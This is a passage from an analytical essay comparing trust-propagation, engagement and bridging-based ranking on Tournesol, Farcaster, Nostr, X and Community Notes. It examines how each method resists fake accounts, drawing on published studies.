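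Hoang and colleagues prove that a user's vouches can raise the total trust of all users by at most four times that user's own trust. If a seed turns dishonest and vouches for a thousand Sybils that all vouch for one another, the Sybils together get 3.9 units of trust. This limit is similar to the one on a closed group in personalized PageRank, but here each account's trust is also capped at 1, so no account can become more powerful than an ordinary seed.

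The proof doesn't limit the number of dishonest seeds. An administrator of an approved domain who created a thousand addresses would have a thousand fully trusted accounts. Tournesol therefore depends on the owners of these domains to give each person only one address.

An earlier version of the site, which *Tournesol* (2021) describes, learned its scores only from verified contributors. Users wanted people without trust to have some influence too, so Solidago now gives them a small vote. For each video, it adds up the trust of everyone who has compared it and calls the total T. It then raises the votes of people with little trust to a common minimum, set so that the extra voting power adds up to no more than

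2 + 0.1 × T

Nobody gets more than one full vote, and a comparison that a user keeps private counts half as much as a public one.

Suppose 20 fully trusted people have compared a video about flood safety, and the seller of counterfeit pills attacks it with a thousand Sybils that have no trust. Together, the Sybils get four votes, or a sixth of the total. If one dishonest seed has vouched for them as above, they get about 8.3 votes, or 29%. On a video that only two trusted people have compared, a thousand untrusted Sybils would get 2.2 votes, a majority. Many videos may be this vulnerable, since the average video has appeared in only about 11 comparisons, several of which may come from the same person.

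### From votes to a score

Solidago turns each person's comparisons into a personal score for every video they have compared. It then puts these scores on a common scale, because one person may compare only excellent videos and another only bad ones. It bases this scale on the 100 people who have compared the most videos, among those with a trust of at least 0.1.

A video's overall score is roughly the 20th percentile of its personal scores, weighted by votes. About four-fifths of the votes therefore put the video at that level or higher, and a video that half the raters love and half hate ends up with a low score. Solidago also pulls every overall score toward zero, so that a handful of votes can't produce an extreme result. Hoang and colleagues prove that each vote can move the score by at most 0.1 at this step. Finally, the site converts a score x to a scale from −100 to 100:

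Displayed score = 100x/√(1 + x²)

This protects the ranking even where Sybils hold all the votes. If nobody else has compared the seller's advertisement, the Sybils have two votes and can raise its score to at most 0.2, which the site displays as about 20. Twenty fully trusted people could raise a video's displayed score as high as 89.

Using a low percentile makes it easier to lower a video's score than to raise it. If the seller's Sybils cast a sixth of the votes on the flood video, they could lower its score from the 20th percentile of honest opinion to about the 4th, but raise it only to the 24th. These figures leave out the pull toward zero. The limit of 0.1 per vote still applies, so four Sybil votes could lower a displayed score of 71 no further than 51.

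### Tests against fake contributors

Hoang and colleagues tested Solidago on simulated users. Trustworthy users had broadly similar tastes, while untrustworthy ones rated everything the opposite way and vouched for one another. The researchers varied the share of trustworthy users and measured how closely the final scores matched the true ones, averaging the results over 100 runs.

With a strict limit on how far each vote could move a score, the final scores still correlated positively with the true ones when most users were untrustworthy. (The paper has "a majority of trustworthy users" here, evidently by mistake.) When most users were trustworthy, a looser limit gave more accurate scores. The best limit therefore depends on how many users are fake, which a service doesn't know when it chooses the limit.

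In the simulation, every seed was trustworthy. Trustworthy users vouched for each other, and so did untrustworthy users, with no mention of attack edges between the two groups. The test therefore shows what happens when fake accounts are numerous but isolated, the easiest case for any method based on seeds.

There is even less evidence about the quality of Tournesol's recommendations. The researchers did not survey users, though they mention that several active users saw a significant improvement in how the site interpreted their ratings. The site is also a poor test of resistance to a determined attacker, because it doesn't control YouTube's recommendations and a spammer gains little from ranking high on it.

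### OpenRank on Farcaster

Farcaster, a social network similar to X, attracts more spam because many of its users trade and tip in digital currencies. By April 2025, it had more than a million users, 231,000 of them active each month, according to *Behind Farcaster* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Anyone can download its posts, called casts, and its record of who follows whom, so outside companies can compute rankings for it.

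One of these companies, Karma3 Labs, built OpenRank, which applies EigenTrust to Farcaster. The company's *Profile Ranking Algorithms* describes two versions. The first uses only follows as links. The second also uses other interactions, with a weight of 1 for a follow or a like, 3 for a recast (a repost), 6 for a reply and 12 for a mention. For a ranking of the whole network, trust starts from more than 70 influencers and VIPs, whom Karma3 Labs took from a public dashboard. For a personal ranking, it starts from the user.

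Karma3 Labs argues that a cluster of spam accounts can't raise a profile's rank much by engaging with it, because the cluster has a low rank itself. That is true as long as trusted people ignore the cluster. But a reply is a much weaker sign of trust than a friendship, and an operator could collect attack edges just by annoying people. Suppose Farid follows ten accounts and has liked 20 of their posts, for a total weight of 30. If he sends one angry reply to a Sybil, the Sybil gets 6/36, or a sixth, of the trust he passes on. If he also mentions the Sybil in a post to warn his friends, its share rises to three-eighths.

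*035 Ahead of the Curve*, written by a Farcaster user, explains that OpenRank also scored each cast to rank it in a feed. Airstack's *FarScores, FarBoost, and Cast Scores* describes a similar product, which identified good casts using a score for each account's influence. Airstack's account scores could only rise, so an account with a high score would have kept it even after it began posting spam.

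Stronger links can leave out much of a network. In an example that BlockBeats published in Chinese, a developer applied OpenRank to a Farcaster channel and used payments between members as links. In the channel, 65,755 members had sent money to others, but trust from the chosen seeds could reach only 19% of the network. The developer suspected that some of the payments were fake trades. Many of the members left out may have been honest people who had never received money from anyone connected to a seed.

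### What replaced OpenRank

Karma3 Labs is shutting down, according to an undated report by Coinlive. Founder Sahil Dewan announced that the company would stop development after three and a half years, return its remaining money to investors and leave its code public. The company had failed to find a business model that would let it keep growing. Dewan said OpenRank had scored more than 10 million blockchain users, helped distribute over $50 million in rewards and supported more than 50 integrations with other products. Neither these figures nor the shutdown shows whether the rankings were good.

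Anyone can still run OpenRank's code, but OpenRank has lost at least one way to reach readers. Neynar, a company that supplies Farcaster data to app developers, used to let them choose OpenRank to rank their feeds of trending casts. An earlier version of Neynar's page *Rank High Quality Conversations* described this option, but a later version doesn't mention it.

Farcaster also changed hands in January 2026, when Neynar took it over as its founders left. Bloomberg's *Crypto Social Platform To Repay $180 Million to Venture Backers* (2026) reports that the company behind Farcaster planned to return all the money venture capitalists had invested. Roberts (2026) writes in Fortune that Farcaster may mark the peak of an era in which crypto companies hoped to give people ownership of their data.

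Neynar's account score is widely used on Farcaster. A machine-learning model, trained on accounts Neynar has already scored, gives each account a score from 0 to 1. According to Neynar (2025), the Base app uses the score to filter replies and notifications, some AI agents use it to decide whom to answer, and other apps use it to decide who receives tokens. Neynar keeps the formula secret because it expects people would otherwise exploit it. It says the score measures spam, not whether an account is run by a human, so a useful bot can score higher than an annoying person.

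At least in Neynar's products, a secret classifier has thus replaced a public method that started from named seeds. Neynar checks how well the classifier reproduces the scores it was trained on. This tests whether the classifier has learned Neynar's judgments, but not whether those judgments are right or hard to evade, so neither the replacement nor the check proves that the classifier resists fake accounts better.

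### What token rewards did to posting

Scores attract more manipulation when they bring money. Farcaster provides unusually good evidence on this because other developers could set up their own rewards for its users. In *Beyond Single-Tokenomics*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied an April 2025 copy of the network with 894,678 accounts, along with 87.7 million digital token transfers. They compared people who received rewards with similar people who did not, over the four weeks before and after the rewards.

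Some rewards were tips from other users, and others came from formulas that scored users' activity. Most rewards made people post more without making their posts more popular. Only tips in a token called DEGEN and Farcaster's official weekly payments in digital dollars clearly increased the likes people received. No reward increased reposts, and the official payments reduced them. Yang and colleagues suggest that people had shifted toward posts that got a quick reaction but that few readers thought worth sharing.

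Rewards also brought people more followers but didn't lead them to follow more accounts, and repeated formula-based payments led some to follow fewer. In a trust graph built from follows, popular accounts would then gain links while adding few to lesser-known accounts, so trust would tend to concentrate in the popular ones.

Each scheme's rules strongly affected how many newcomers took part. Up to 70% of participants were new under DEGEN's nomination system, compared with 7.6% under another token, MOXIE, whose formula scored people's behavior. Yang and colleagues measured inequality in rewards with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone receives the same amount and 1 if one person receives everything. The coefficient ranged from 0.72 to 0.94. MOXIE had the lowest, despite admitting so few newcomers, because it passed part of each person's reward on to their followers.

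The study examined who got paid, not how a feed ordered posts, so it is not a test of OpenRank. It also measured quality by likes and reposts, which fake accounts can supply. In a shorter version of the study, Yang and colleagues (2026) recommend changing the scoring formulas regularly and adding safeguards against collusion. Regular changes would make manipulation harder, but honest users would also find it harder to understand why they gain or lose influence.

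### Competing scores on Nostr

On Nostr, people identify themselves with cryptographic keys and can post through any server. Anyone can open an account for free, without permission, so apps need another way to recognize spam. Several providers publish trust scores for this purpose, and users or their apps choose which provider's scores to use.

Providers score accounts in different ways. Relatr combines an account's distance in the social graph with checks on its profile. Each copy of Relatr measures distance from one chosen account, so different operators can give the same person different scores, according to OpenSats' *Web of Trust*. MaximumSats runs PageRank on the follow graph and gives each account a score from 0 to 100. In February 2026, its graph had 51,551 accounts and 622,402 follows, or only about 12 follows per account, according to MaximumSats' *Thursday*.

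The operator of MaximumSats reports that changing the seeds significantly reshuffled the 200 highest-ranked accounts. This is plausible, because trust in such a sparse network stays close to the seeds. But the operator did not say how many accounts moved or how far, and nobody else appears to have published a test. Even a large reshuffle would not show that any of the rankings was wrong, since two readers with different interests might reasonably want different accounts at the top. However, a reader who never chose the seeds may not realize how much the ranking depends on them.

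Nostr apps mostly use the scores to filter replies and private messages. An app can hide replies from accounts with a score of zero. This stops someone who only opens new accounts, but it also hides knowledgeable strangers. When the Nostr user inkan objected that valuable posts might come from outside the graph, the operator of MaximumSats agreed that newcomers were a problem for this approach.

### A prototype for music

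Most of these scores apply to people, and a feed still has to turn them into a ranking of posts. *Web3Recommend* (Madhwal and Pouwelse, 2023) describes a prototype that scores people and ranks songs together, built for a music-sharing app called MusicDAO. A random walk starts at Ana, moves to a song she has played, then to someone else who played it, then to another of that person's songs, and so on. The songs these walks visit most often become her recommendations. If Ana has played nothing yet, the walks start from people who score as close to her under personalized PageRank.

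The walk follows links backward as well as forward, so Sybils can easily enter it without anyone accepting a friend request. An operator can find a song that Ana likes and have a thousand accounts play it, and some of her walks will then pass through those accounts to the song the operator wants to promote. Madhwal and Pouwelse therefore added the decay rules from MeritRank, which limit how much Sybils can gain from random walks. In simulated attacks on a network based on data from real music services, they found that these rules resisted Sybils without making honest recommendations much less relevant. The prototype shows that the combination can run on a phone, but not how well it would resist real attackers.

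### X's hidden reputation score

X, formerly Twitter, had computed account scores for far longer than any of these services. At a conference in 2010, co-founder Ev Williams revealed that it had a hidden reputation score for every user. Search Engine Land reported that he would have liked to publish the score but agreed with his interviewer that people would then game it.

The PageRank score that fed X's 2025 engagement model is called tweepcred in the code X published. Paid subscriptions had a more visible effect on the feed. The ranking formula in the code Twitter released in 2023 multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by two to four, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which warns that this did not mean two to four times as many readers.

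Reputation on Twitter was also open to false accusations. In March and April 2023, groups of accounts lowered their targets' reputation scores by unfollowing, muting, blocking and reporting them together, according to an entry in a public list of software vulnerabilities reproduced in releasealert.dev's *twitter/the-algorithm*. The company answered that it had deliberately let such negative reactions affect the ranking.

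X's PageRank score, tweepcred, seems to have disappeared from the feed in 2026. In January, X released the code of a new system built on a model adapted from Grok, a chatbot by its sister company xAI, as PPC Land reported. X states in its May 2026 notes that it has removed every hand-designed input to the ranking, and it does not list tweepcred among the components. The model learns mainly from what each reader has liked, replied to and shared. The system still uses some information about the social graph, including a score for mutual follows, and X may still compute tweepcred for purposes outside the published code.

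### Seeds, newcomers and missing tests

The surviving approaches give newcomers very different starting positions:

| | What the score is based on | Who chooses the starting point | A newcomer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournesol | Vouches | The site, by approving email domains | A small vote, or a full one with an approved address |
| OpenRank | Follows and other interactions | The developer, or the reader in a personal ranking | No trust |
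| MaximumSats on Nostr | Follows | The provider | No trust unless someone in the graph follows them |
| Neynar's score | A trained model | Neynar, by scoring the training accounts | 0.5 out of 1 |

OpenRank's choice of seeds favored people who were already famous. If it used a reset probability of 0.15, each of 70 equal seeds would hold at least 0.2% of all trust, more than 2,000 times the average in a network of a million accounts. Tournesol's cap prevents such large differences in voting power, though its 100 most active trusted users still set the scale for everyone else. A personal ranking reduces the power of celebrities, but it can have almost nothing to rank for a reader with few contacts.

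Newcomers have the best chance on Tournesol because it scores the people who rate videos rather than those who make them. An unknown filmmaker with no trust can reach the top if enough trusted people compare the film with others and prefer it. On Nostr, the filmmaker would first need a follow from somebody the provider's seeds can reach.

Neynar gives new accounts a generous starting score of 0.5 and updates it every hour for their first 30 days so that good users don't leave in frustration. But Sybils start with the same score. If an app weighted likes by it, a thousand new Sybils would count for as much as 500 users with perfect scores until Neynar lowered their scores. Farcaster's annual fee provides some protection. At the 2025 rate of $2 per account, a thousand accounts would have cost $2,000. But Farcaster had lowered the fee three times from its original $7, which made Sybils cheaper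 as well as helping honest people join.

Nearly all the evidence on how these services withstand manipulation comes from the people who built them. The main outside study, by Yang and colleagues, examined rewards instead of rankings. Tournesol would be the easiest to test independently, because its code and many of its comparisons are public. Researchers could add simulated Sybils to the real data, give them vouches from a few real users, and measure how many videos change rank. To find out whether the ranking is any good, they would also need people who don't use Tournesol to judge the videos it recommends.

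## Does ranking by trust avoid the faults of ranking by engagement?

Ranking by engagement can go wrong even when every account belongs to a real person. People often reply to posts because the posts annoy them, so a feed that favors posts likely to get replies will show them more posts that annoy them. Ranking by trust avoids this problem only if it relies on something other than people's reactions.

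### What engagement ranking does to a feed

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One feed was the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm picked for the user, and the other was the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users answered questions about all the tweets, in random order.

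The researchers measured differences in standard deviations (SD), which compare an effect with how much tweets normally vary. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD) than those in the newest-first feed, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17 SD). When asked whether they wanted to see such tweets, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall (0.06 SD), but they liked its political tweets less than those in the newest-first feed (0.18 SD).

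Later studies found similar results. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a survey of 715 X users about their values, which found that posts at odds with those values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that matched them. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 2,000 Americans to custom feeds on Bluesky, a network similar to X, for eight weeks around the 2024 election. An engagement-based feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a newest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. A third feed, which demoted toxic posts and people who post constantly, showed less outrage than the engagement-based one, and its users also enjoyed Bluesky more after the election.

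The effects on people's attitudes are smaller and less consistent. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. Participants who saw fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder.

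The largest such test came out of a competition for new feed algorithms. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used five alternative algorithms to re-rank Facebook, Reddit and X for 9,386 desktop users between September 2024 and February 2025. On average, the algorithms narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for opponents or support for partisan violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences. The browser extension used in the test couldn't change feeds on phones, so a platform that made the same changes might see larger effects.

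Turning an algorithm off seems to do even less. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved toward more conservative positions on policy and current events, but people who switched away from it did not move back. Neither switch affected hostility between parties. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election also found no effect on attitudes from a newest-first feed. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that this result is harder to interpret because Facebook's emergency changes to its algorithm after the election reduced misinformation.

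There is good evidence that engagement ranking fills feeds with angrier posts than people want, but only weak evidence that it makes them hate their opponents. The first finding is reason enough to look for a better signal, although people may spend less time on a platform that uses one. *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (ProMarket, 2025) describes an experiment in which hiding toxic posts reduced daily time on Facebook by about 9%. But in Stray and colleagues' test, time on Facebook fell by only 0.37 minutes a day, and time on X rose by 0.32 minutes.

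### Three uses of a signal

A like can serve three purposes in a ranking. It can help decide who counts, it can express what those people endorse, and it can be what the system tries to maximize. Replacing engagement in one of these roles leaves it in the others:

| | Who counts | How they endorse a post | What the system ranks by |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's feed | Any account that X hasn't filtered out | Likes, replies and other reactions | Reactions it predicts from this reader |
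| Likes weighted by trust | Accounts that trust reaches from the seeds | Likes | The total trust of the people who liked the post |
| Tournesol | Mainly people with approved email addresses or vouches | Comparisons between two videos | A level that most of the votes support |

Weighting likes by trust does not change why people give them. Suppose the flood warning has 200 likes and a post falsely accusing the mayor of causing the flood has 500, all from honest people with one unit of trust each. The accusation beats the warning by 500 to 200, as it would in a plain count. People who want an audience will also notice that the accusation did better.

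Engagement does more damage when it helps build the trust graph itself. The author of the accusation would gain trust from angry replies in a graph that counts replies as links, as one version of OpenRank did. That trust would raise the author's later posts in the ranking, including ones nobody had reacted to yet.

Even a graph made only of follows can reflect engagement ranking. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to X's algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. In a newest-first feed at the end of the study, these people would have seen 60% more posts by conservative accounts than people who had never switched. This comparison covers only the few hundred participants who shared their feeds, but the mechanism is plausible, since people can only follow accounts they have come across. If X computed trust from today's follows, the results would partly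 depend on which accounts its old algorithm had shown people.

Explicit vouches and comparisons avoid this problem better. Someone who vouches for an account or prefers one video to another is answering a question, so an author gains nothing by provoking them into a reply. Milli and colleagues give some idea of what would change. They re-ranked about twenty tweets for each user by whether that user had said they wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's.

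But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want therefore filters out posts that provoke them, but not posts that flatter them. Users might also have chosen civil posts by opponents if the pool had been larger, since the twenty tweets may have included few of them.

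Milli and colleagues note that platforms also rarely have explicit answers from users, which is a major reason engagement is still the usual target. Almost everyone who uses a feed produces clicks and viewing time without trying, but answering a question takes effort.

### Trusting a person and judging a post

A trust score exists before the post it is used to rank, so it can't reflect whether that post is accurate. Suppose Ben is an engineer who is usually right about river levels and usually wrong about vitamins. Chloe has accepted his friend request because they work together. SybilRank needs that link only as evidence that Ben is a real person, which he is. Using the same link to promote his post about vitamins would require it to be evidence that he knows something about them.

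The assumption gets weaker as trust passes through more people. Ana may trust Ben to be honest, and Ben may trust Dev to repair his car, but that doesn't mean Ana should read Dev's advice on medicine. A service could ask for separate vouches on each subject, but each subject's graph would then have fewer links, which would leave more honest people with no trust at all.

Honest people also like to share things that are false or of low quality. Dolan (2025), in *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news*, reports on an analysis of millions of posts across seven platforms, in which users tended to engage more with lower-quality news and with news that matched a platform's dominant politics. If the people near a seed share those tastes, trust propagation will pass them on. The theorems about spam resistance and Sybil tolerance don't rule this out, because they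 limit only the attacker's share of influence.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a network that had no fake accounts. A language model played 500 users, with biographies based on real people who had answered an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow someone. Three familiar problems appeared:

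- Users mostly followed people with the same politics. The researchers measured this with an index that is −1 when all follows stay within a political group and 0 when half of them cross between groups. It averaged −0.84, which means about 92% of follows stayed within a group.
- A tenth of the users had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90% of all reposts.
- More partisan users had slightly more followers, though the correlation was only 0.11.

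Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm. That conclusion is too strong for the basic version of their model, which filled half of every timeline with strangers' posts that already had many reposts, a simple form of engagement ranking.

A second version tests the effect of engagement ranking more cleanly by filling that half of the timeline with strangers' newest posts instead. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts. But users were just as likely to follow their own side, and partisan users gained a larger advantage than before. In this model, engagement ranking caused much of the concentration of followers and reposts, but the division came from users' own choices about whom to follow.

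Trust propagation depends on those same choices. Suppose a network has two equally large political camps, and 8% of everyone's follows cross between them. If the seed belongs to the first camp, personalized PageRank with ε = 0.15 gives the second camp 24% of the trust. Likes weighted by that trust would let the first camp outvote the second by about three to one, even without Sybils. Splitting the seeds evenly between the camps would restore the overall balance, but a personal ranking, with the reader as the only seed, would still favor the reader's own camp.

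The simulation is weak evidence about real people because language models can reproduce stereotypes of how Democrats and Republicans behave, and the researchers ran each version only five times. They also did not test ranking by trust, and they describe their findings as a starting point for further inquiry. Simulated users may be more useful for choosing which ideas to try on real users, which is how *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses them.

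### Ranking by agreement between opponents

Bridging-based ranking is the main alternative to trust propagation among methods that can work without engagement. It favors content that wins approval from people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, where users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Meta, TikTok and Google have introduced similar systems.

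Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the model at the core of Community Notes, which estimates the rating that user u will give to note n:

Estimated rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the average rating, and i(u) is how generously the user tends to rate. The user's viewpoint is f(u) and the note's slant is f(n), so their product is large when a note suits a user's politics. The remaining term, i(n), is the note's quality. X's software fits all these numbers together to bring the estimates close to the real ratings, with a penalty on large values. It displays a note only if i(n) is above a threshold, typically 0.40. The software infers viewpoints from who agrees with whom, without labels for which users are on the left or the right.

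Suppose that μ is 0.5, that no user is especially generous or harsh, and that there are two camps, with viewpoints of 1 and −1. Apart from the last row, where the penalty has to settle the answer, the table ignores the penalty:

| Ratings | Slant f(n) | Quality i(n) | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both camps find the note helpful | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| One camp finds it helpful, the other does not | 0.5 | 0 | No |
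| Only one camp rates it, and finds it helpful | 0.25 | 0.25 | No |

In the last row, quality and slant must add up to 0.5, but the ratings don't determine how much belongs to each. If the penalties on both are equal, the software splits the total evenly, giving each 0.25. More ratings from the same camp don't change the quality, so a thousand fake accounts that all rate like members of one camp can't get the note displayed.

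Community Notes thus keeps engagement out of all three roles. Raters answer a question about the note. The model estimates their ratings, but X selects notes by the part of the approval that raters' viewpoints don't explain. Bridging doesn't guarantee this, because a service could run the same equation on likes and promote whatever both camps liked on impulse.

### How well bridging works

Agreement between opponents suggests that a note is accurate but doesn't prove it. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) cite research showing that politically balanced groups of ordinary people can identify misinformation about as well as professional fact-checkers. They also cite evidence that people engage less with misleading posts that carry a note. Neither result measures how often notes are right, and they observe that there is no agreed standard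 for judging that.

Community Notes is also slow. According to Goyal and colleagues, notes often appear after the period in which a false post spreads fastest. Most never appear. In the data that Selvam and colleagues used, 7.9% of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025 had the status needed for display, and 88.1% still needed more ratings. That is tolerable for notes, since a post without one looks the same as before. But a feed must rank every post within minutes, usually before members of both camps have rated it.

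Feeds can get around the delay by using software to predict which posts would bridge a divide. Three of the five algorithms that Stray and colleagues tested did this. One promoted posts that a classifier scored highly for qualities such as compassion and reasoning. Another added posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable and engaging. Neither had a statistically significant effect on hostility between parties. The third promoted posts in the same way as the first but also demoted insults and outrage, and it reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations. An algorithm that simply added articles from reliable news organizations reduced it by about as much. All five worked largely with posts that the platforms' own algorithms had already selected, so the experiment doesn't show what a feed built entirely on bridging would look like.

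In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, promoting posts with such qualities weakened the advantage of partisan users and raised the share of follows that crossed between political groups from 8% to 13%, but attention became slightly more concentrated. A bridging feed can also mislead people about what is normal to post. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 participants on a simulated platform. Engagement ranking led people to overestimate how normal it was to post emotional, partisan content, while a bridging algorithm led them to underestimate how normal some of that content was.

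### Faking agreement

Fake accounts can defeat the equation if they pretend to disagree with one another. Selvam and colleagues describe an attack in two stages. First, each fake account rates existing notes as a person with a particular viewpoint would, which is feasible because X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, all the ratings. Then all the accounts rate the attacker's note as helpful, and the software scores it as if people with opposing views had agreed.

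In a simulation with X's data, 100 fake accounts rated 100 notes each and ended up with viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4, much of the range found among real users. Among notes with at least ten ratings and below-median quality, up to 10.7% could have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings each.

They also found that rating a note "not helpful" can sometimes raise its estimated quality. The model in effect fits a straight line to a note's ratings, plotted against the raters' viewpoints, and gets the note's quality from the line's height at viewpoint zero. Suppose everyone who has rated a note has a viewpoint of 0.2 and finds it helpful, which puts its quality at about 0.5. A fake account with a viewpoint of 1 then rates it "not helpful". The line now slopes downward from 0.2 to 1, so it is higher at zero, and without the penalty the quality would rise to 0.75.

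These figures apply only to the core equation. X has other defenses, including a check for groups of accounts that rate together, and it has added protection against this attack. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, so they know the system unusually well but have a stake in how secure it appears. Outsiders can still check the main result because the data are public.

### What trust and bridging could lend each other

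Community Notes is vulnerable because it has to infer its raters' viewpoints from their ratings. Goyal and colleagues point out that new raters start with a viewpoint near zero, and a penalty in the model keeps it there until they have rated enough notes. The model therefore treats new accounts as politically neutral, and neutral raters have the most influence on its estimate of a note's quality.

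A trust graph could supply the missing information. The software could weight each rating by the rater's trust, so that new accounts without links would have no influence. An attacker who now needs nine fake ratings would then need nine units of trust. Each attack edge yielded 0.057 units in the earlier example with personalized PageRank, so the attacker would need about 160 edges, which would cost $160 at a dollar each. That cost would deter pranksters but not a company trying to protect a product.

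Goyal and colleagues instead learn each rater's reliability from the ratings themselves. Their version multiplies a note's quality by a number ρ for each rater, which is high if the rater's judgments, after allowing for politics, tend to match the quality estimated from everyone's ratings. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 election, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the standard model to reach the same accuracy on widely rated notes, which would help with the delay. It also reduced the effect of simulated coordinated attacks. But an operator could earn a high ρ by rating ordinary notes sensibly and then use that influence on the few that matter. A trust graph would be a separate obstacle, since good ratings alone would not create links to honest people.

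Bridging, in turn, could judge individual posts, which trust propagation does not do. Suppose the 500 people who liked the accusation against the mayor all belong to the camp with 76% of the trust, and the other camp thinks it false. In a vote weighted by trust, the accusation gets up to 76% approval. In the bridging model, its quality is zero, as in the second row of the table. The uneven split of trust hardly matters in that model, because the line has to pass close to each camp's average rating, however much trust the camp holds. Bridging would therefore also reduce the harm from choosing too many seeds on one side.

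Ranking by agreement across political camps would not help with falsehoods that both camps believe, or with disputes that don't follow the usual political lines. Community Notes places everyone on a single scale, so if doctors in both camps object to a false claim about vitamins while most other people accept it, the model treats the claim as broadly accepted. Ranking by trust would do better only if the seed accounts and trust links led to the doctors.

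## What can be added to a trust graph to make it hold?

Trust propagation limits how much an operator gains from each attack edge, but not how many attack edges the operator can afford. Attack edges were cheap even before language models. In *SybilFence*, Cao and Yang (2013) bought fake Facebook accounts from several sellers. An account with 50 to 100 friends cost $2 to $6, or 2 to 12 cents per friend, though many of the friends were probably fake too. The researchers told all 174 friends of two of the accounts that the account was fake, and 16 of them cut the link. If only those 16 were real, a link to a real person cost between $0.22 and $1.30. The true price was probably lower, because some real people will have ignored the message.

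A service that accepts this weakness can still make links harder to create, give suspicious links less weight, limit how many accounts one person can open, or protect its seeds.

### Making people answer for those they let in

Vouching with liability means that a member who lets a newcomer in loses something if the newcomer misbehaves. A member who sells a vouch will therefore want at least

Price of a vouch = chance that the site catches the newcomer × what the voucher then loses

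Suppose Farid would lose privileges worth $50 to him if a Sybil he linked to were caught, and the site catches half of all Sybils. An operator then has to offer him more than $25. The seller of counterfeit pills, who needed 200 attack edges to match the flood warning under SumUp, would pay over $5,000 for them instead of $200 at a dollar each. But if the site catches only one Sybil in 50, Farid's price falls to $1 and liability adds nothing, because its effect is proportional to the share of Sybils the site already catches.

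Under the rules in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026), a member who vouches for a newcomer locks up some of their reputation for a year and loses it if the network punishes the newcomer for running fake accounts or colluding. Each member can vouch for up to five newcomers a year. Newcomers are on probation for their first six months and cannot vouch for anyone during that time.

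An AI-run account can easily wait out that year, behave well, and turn to spam once its voucher is no longer liable. The limit of five slows an operator but doesn't stop them. If one Sybil becomes a full member and every Sybil then vouches for five more each year, three rounds of vouching produce 216 accounts, provided they earn enough reputation to lock up. An operator can also hire members who no longer care about their own standing.

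### Invitation trees

Lobsters, a discussion site about computing, uses a milder form of accountability. According to MentionMe's *Lobste.rs*, a newcomer needs an invitation from a member, every profile shows who invited that user, and new accounts face restrictions for 70 days. Unlike a friendship graph, the resulting tree links each account to a single inviter, so moderators can trace where an account came from no matter how many friends it makes later. If a thousand Sybils descend from one invitation, a moderator who catches a few of them knows where to look for the rest.

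A Lobsters user once scraped members' personal data and threatened to publish it. A moderator noticed that the user's inviter had used the site only to promote a security product, and banned several accounts and web domains. The invitation tree helped with the cleanup but had not kept the user out.

A public invitation tree may shame careless inviters, but only if people look at it. *Comments of people you've invited* (March 2026), a Lobsters feature request, pointed out that members could not easily tell how their own invitees were behaving. On Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, only administrators can see who invited a user. A forum proposal, *A system allowing existing user to vouch for new invitees*, would restrict members whose invitees keep getting banned. *Social network where inviting someone makes you accountable for them* (Chirpper, 2026) describes a new network where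 an invitee's behavior changes the inviter's trust score, but it gives no results.

The main drawback for honest newcomers is that they have to know a member. Liability makes this worse, because sensible members will hesitate to invite strangers. Lobsters' founder, stein (2023), wrote that he was proud of the invitation tree but that the site had not grown into what he had hoped. After 13 years it had about 2,500 monthly users, according to the blogger artlu. Its narrow subject may partly explain the low number, but an open network would find it hard to keep requiring invitations. Bluesky required them during its private beta and dropped them in 2024.

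The obvious alternative is to ask strangers to apply in writing, but language models have weakened it. In *The future of forums is lies, I guess* (July 2025), Kyle Kingsbury, who writes as aphyr and helps run a small Mastodon server, described applications that were probably AI-written and praised the particular interests of each server they were sent to. A person could have written them, but researching each server would have taken more effort than a spam account is worth. Willison (2025) quotes Kingsbury's worry that a wrong decision "costs a real human being their connection to a niche community".

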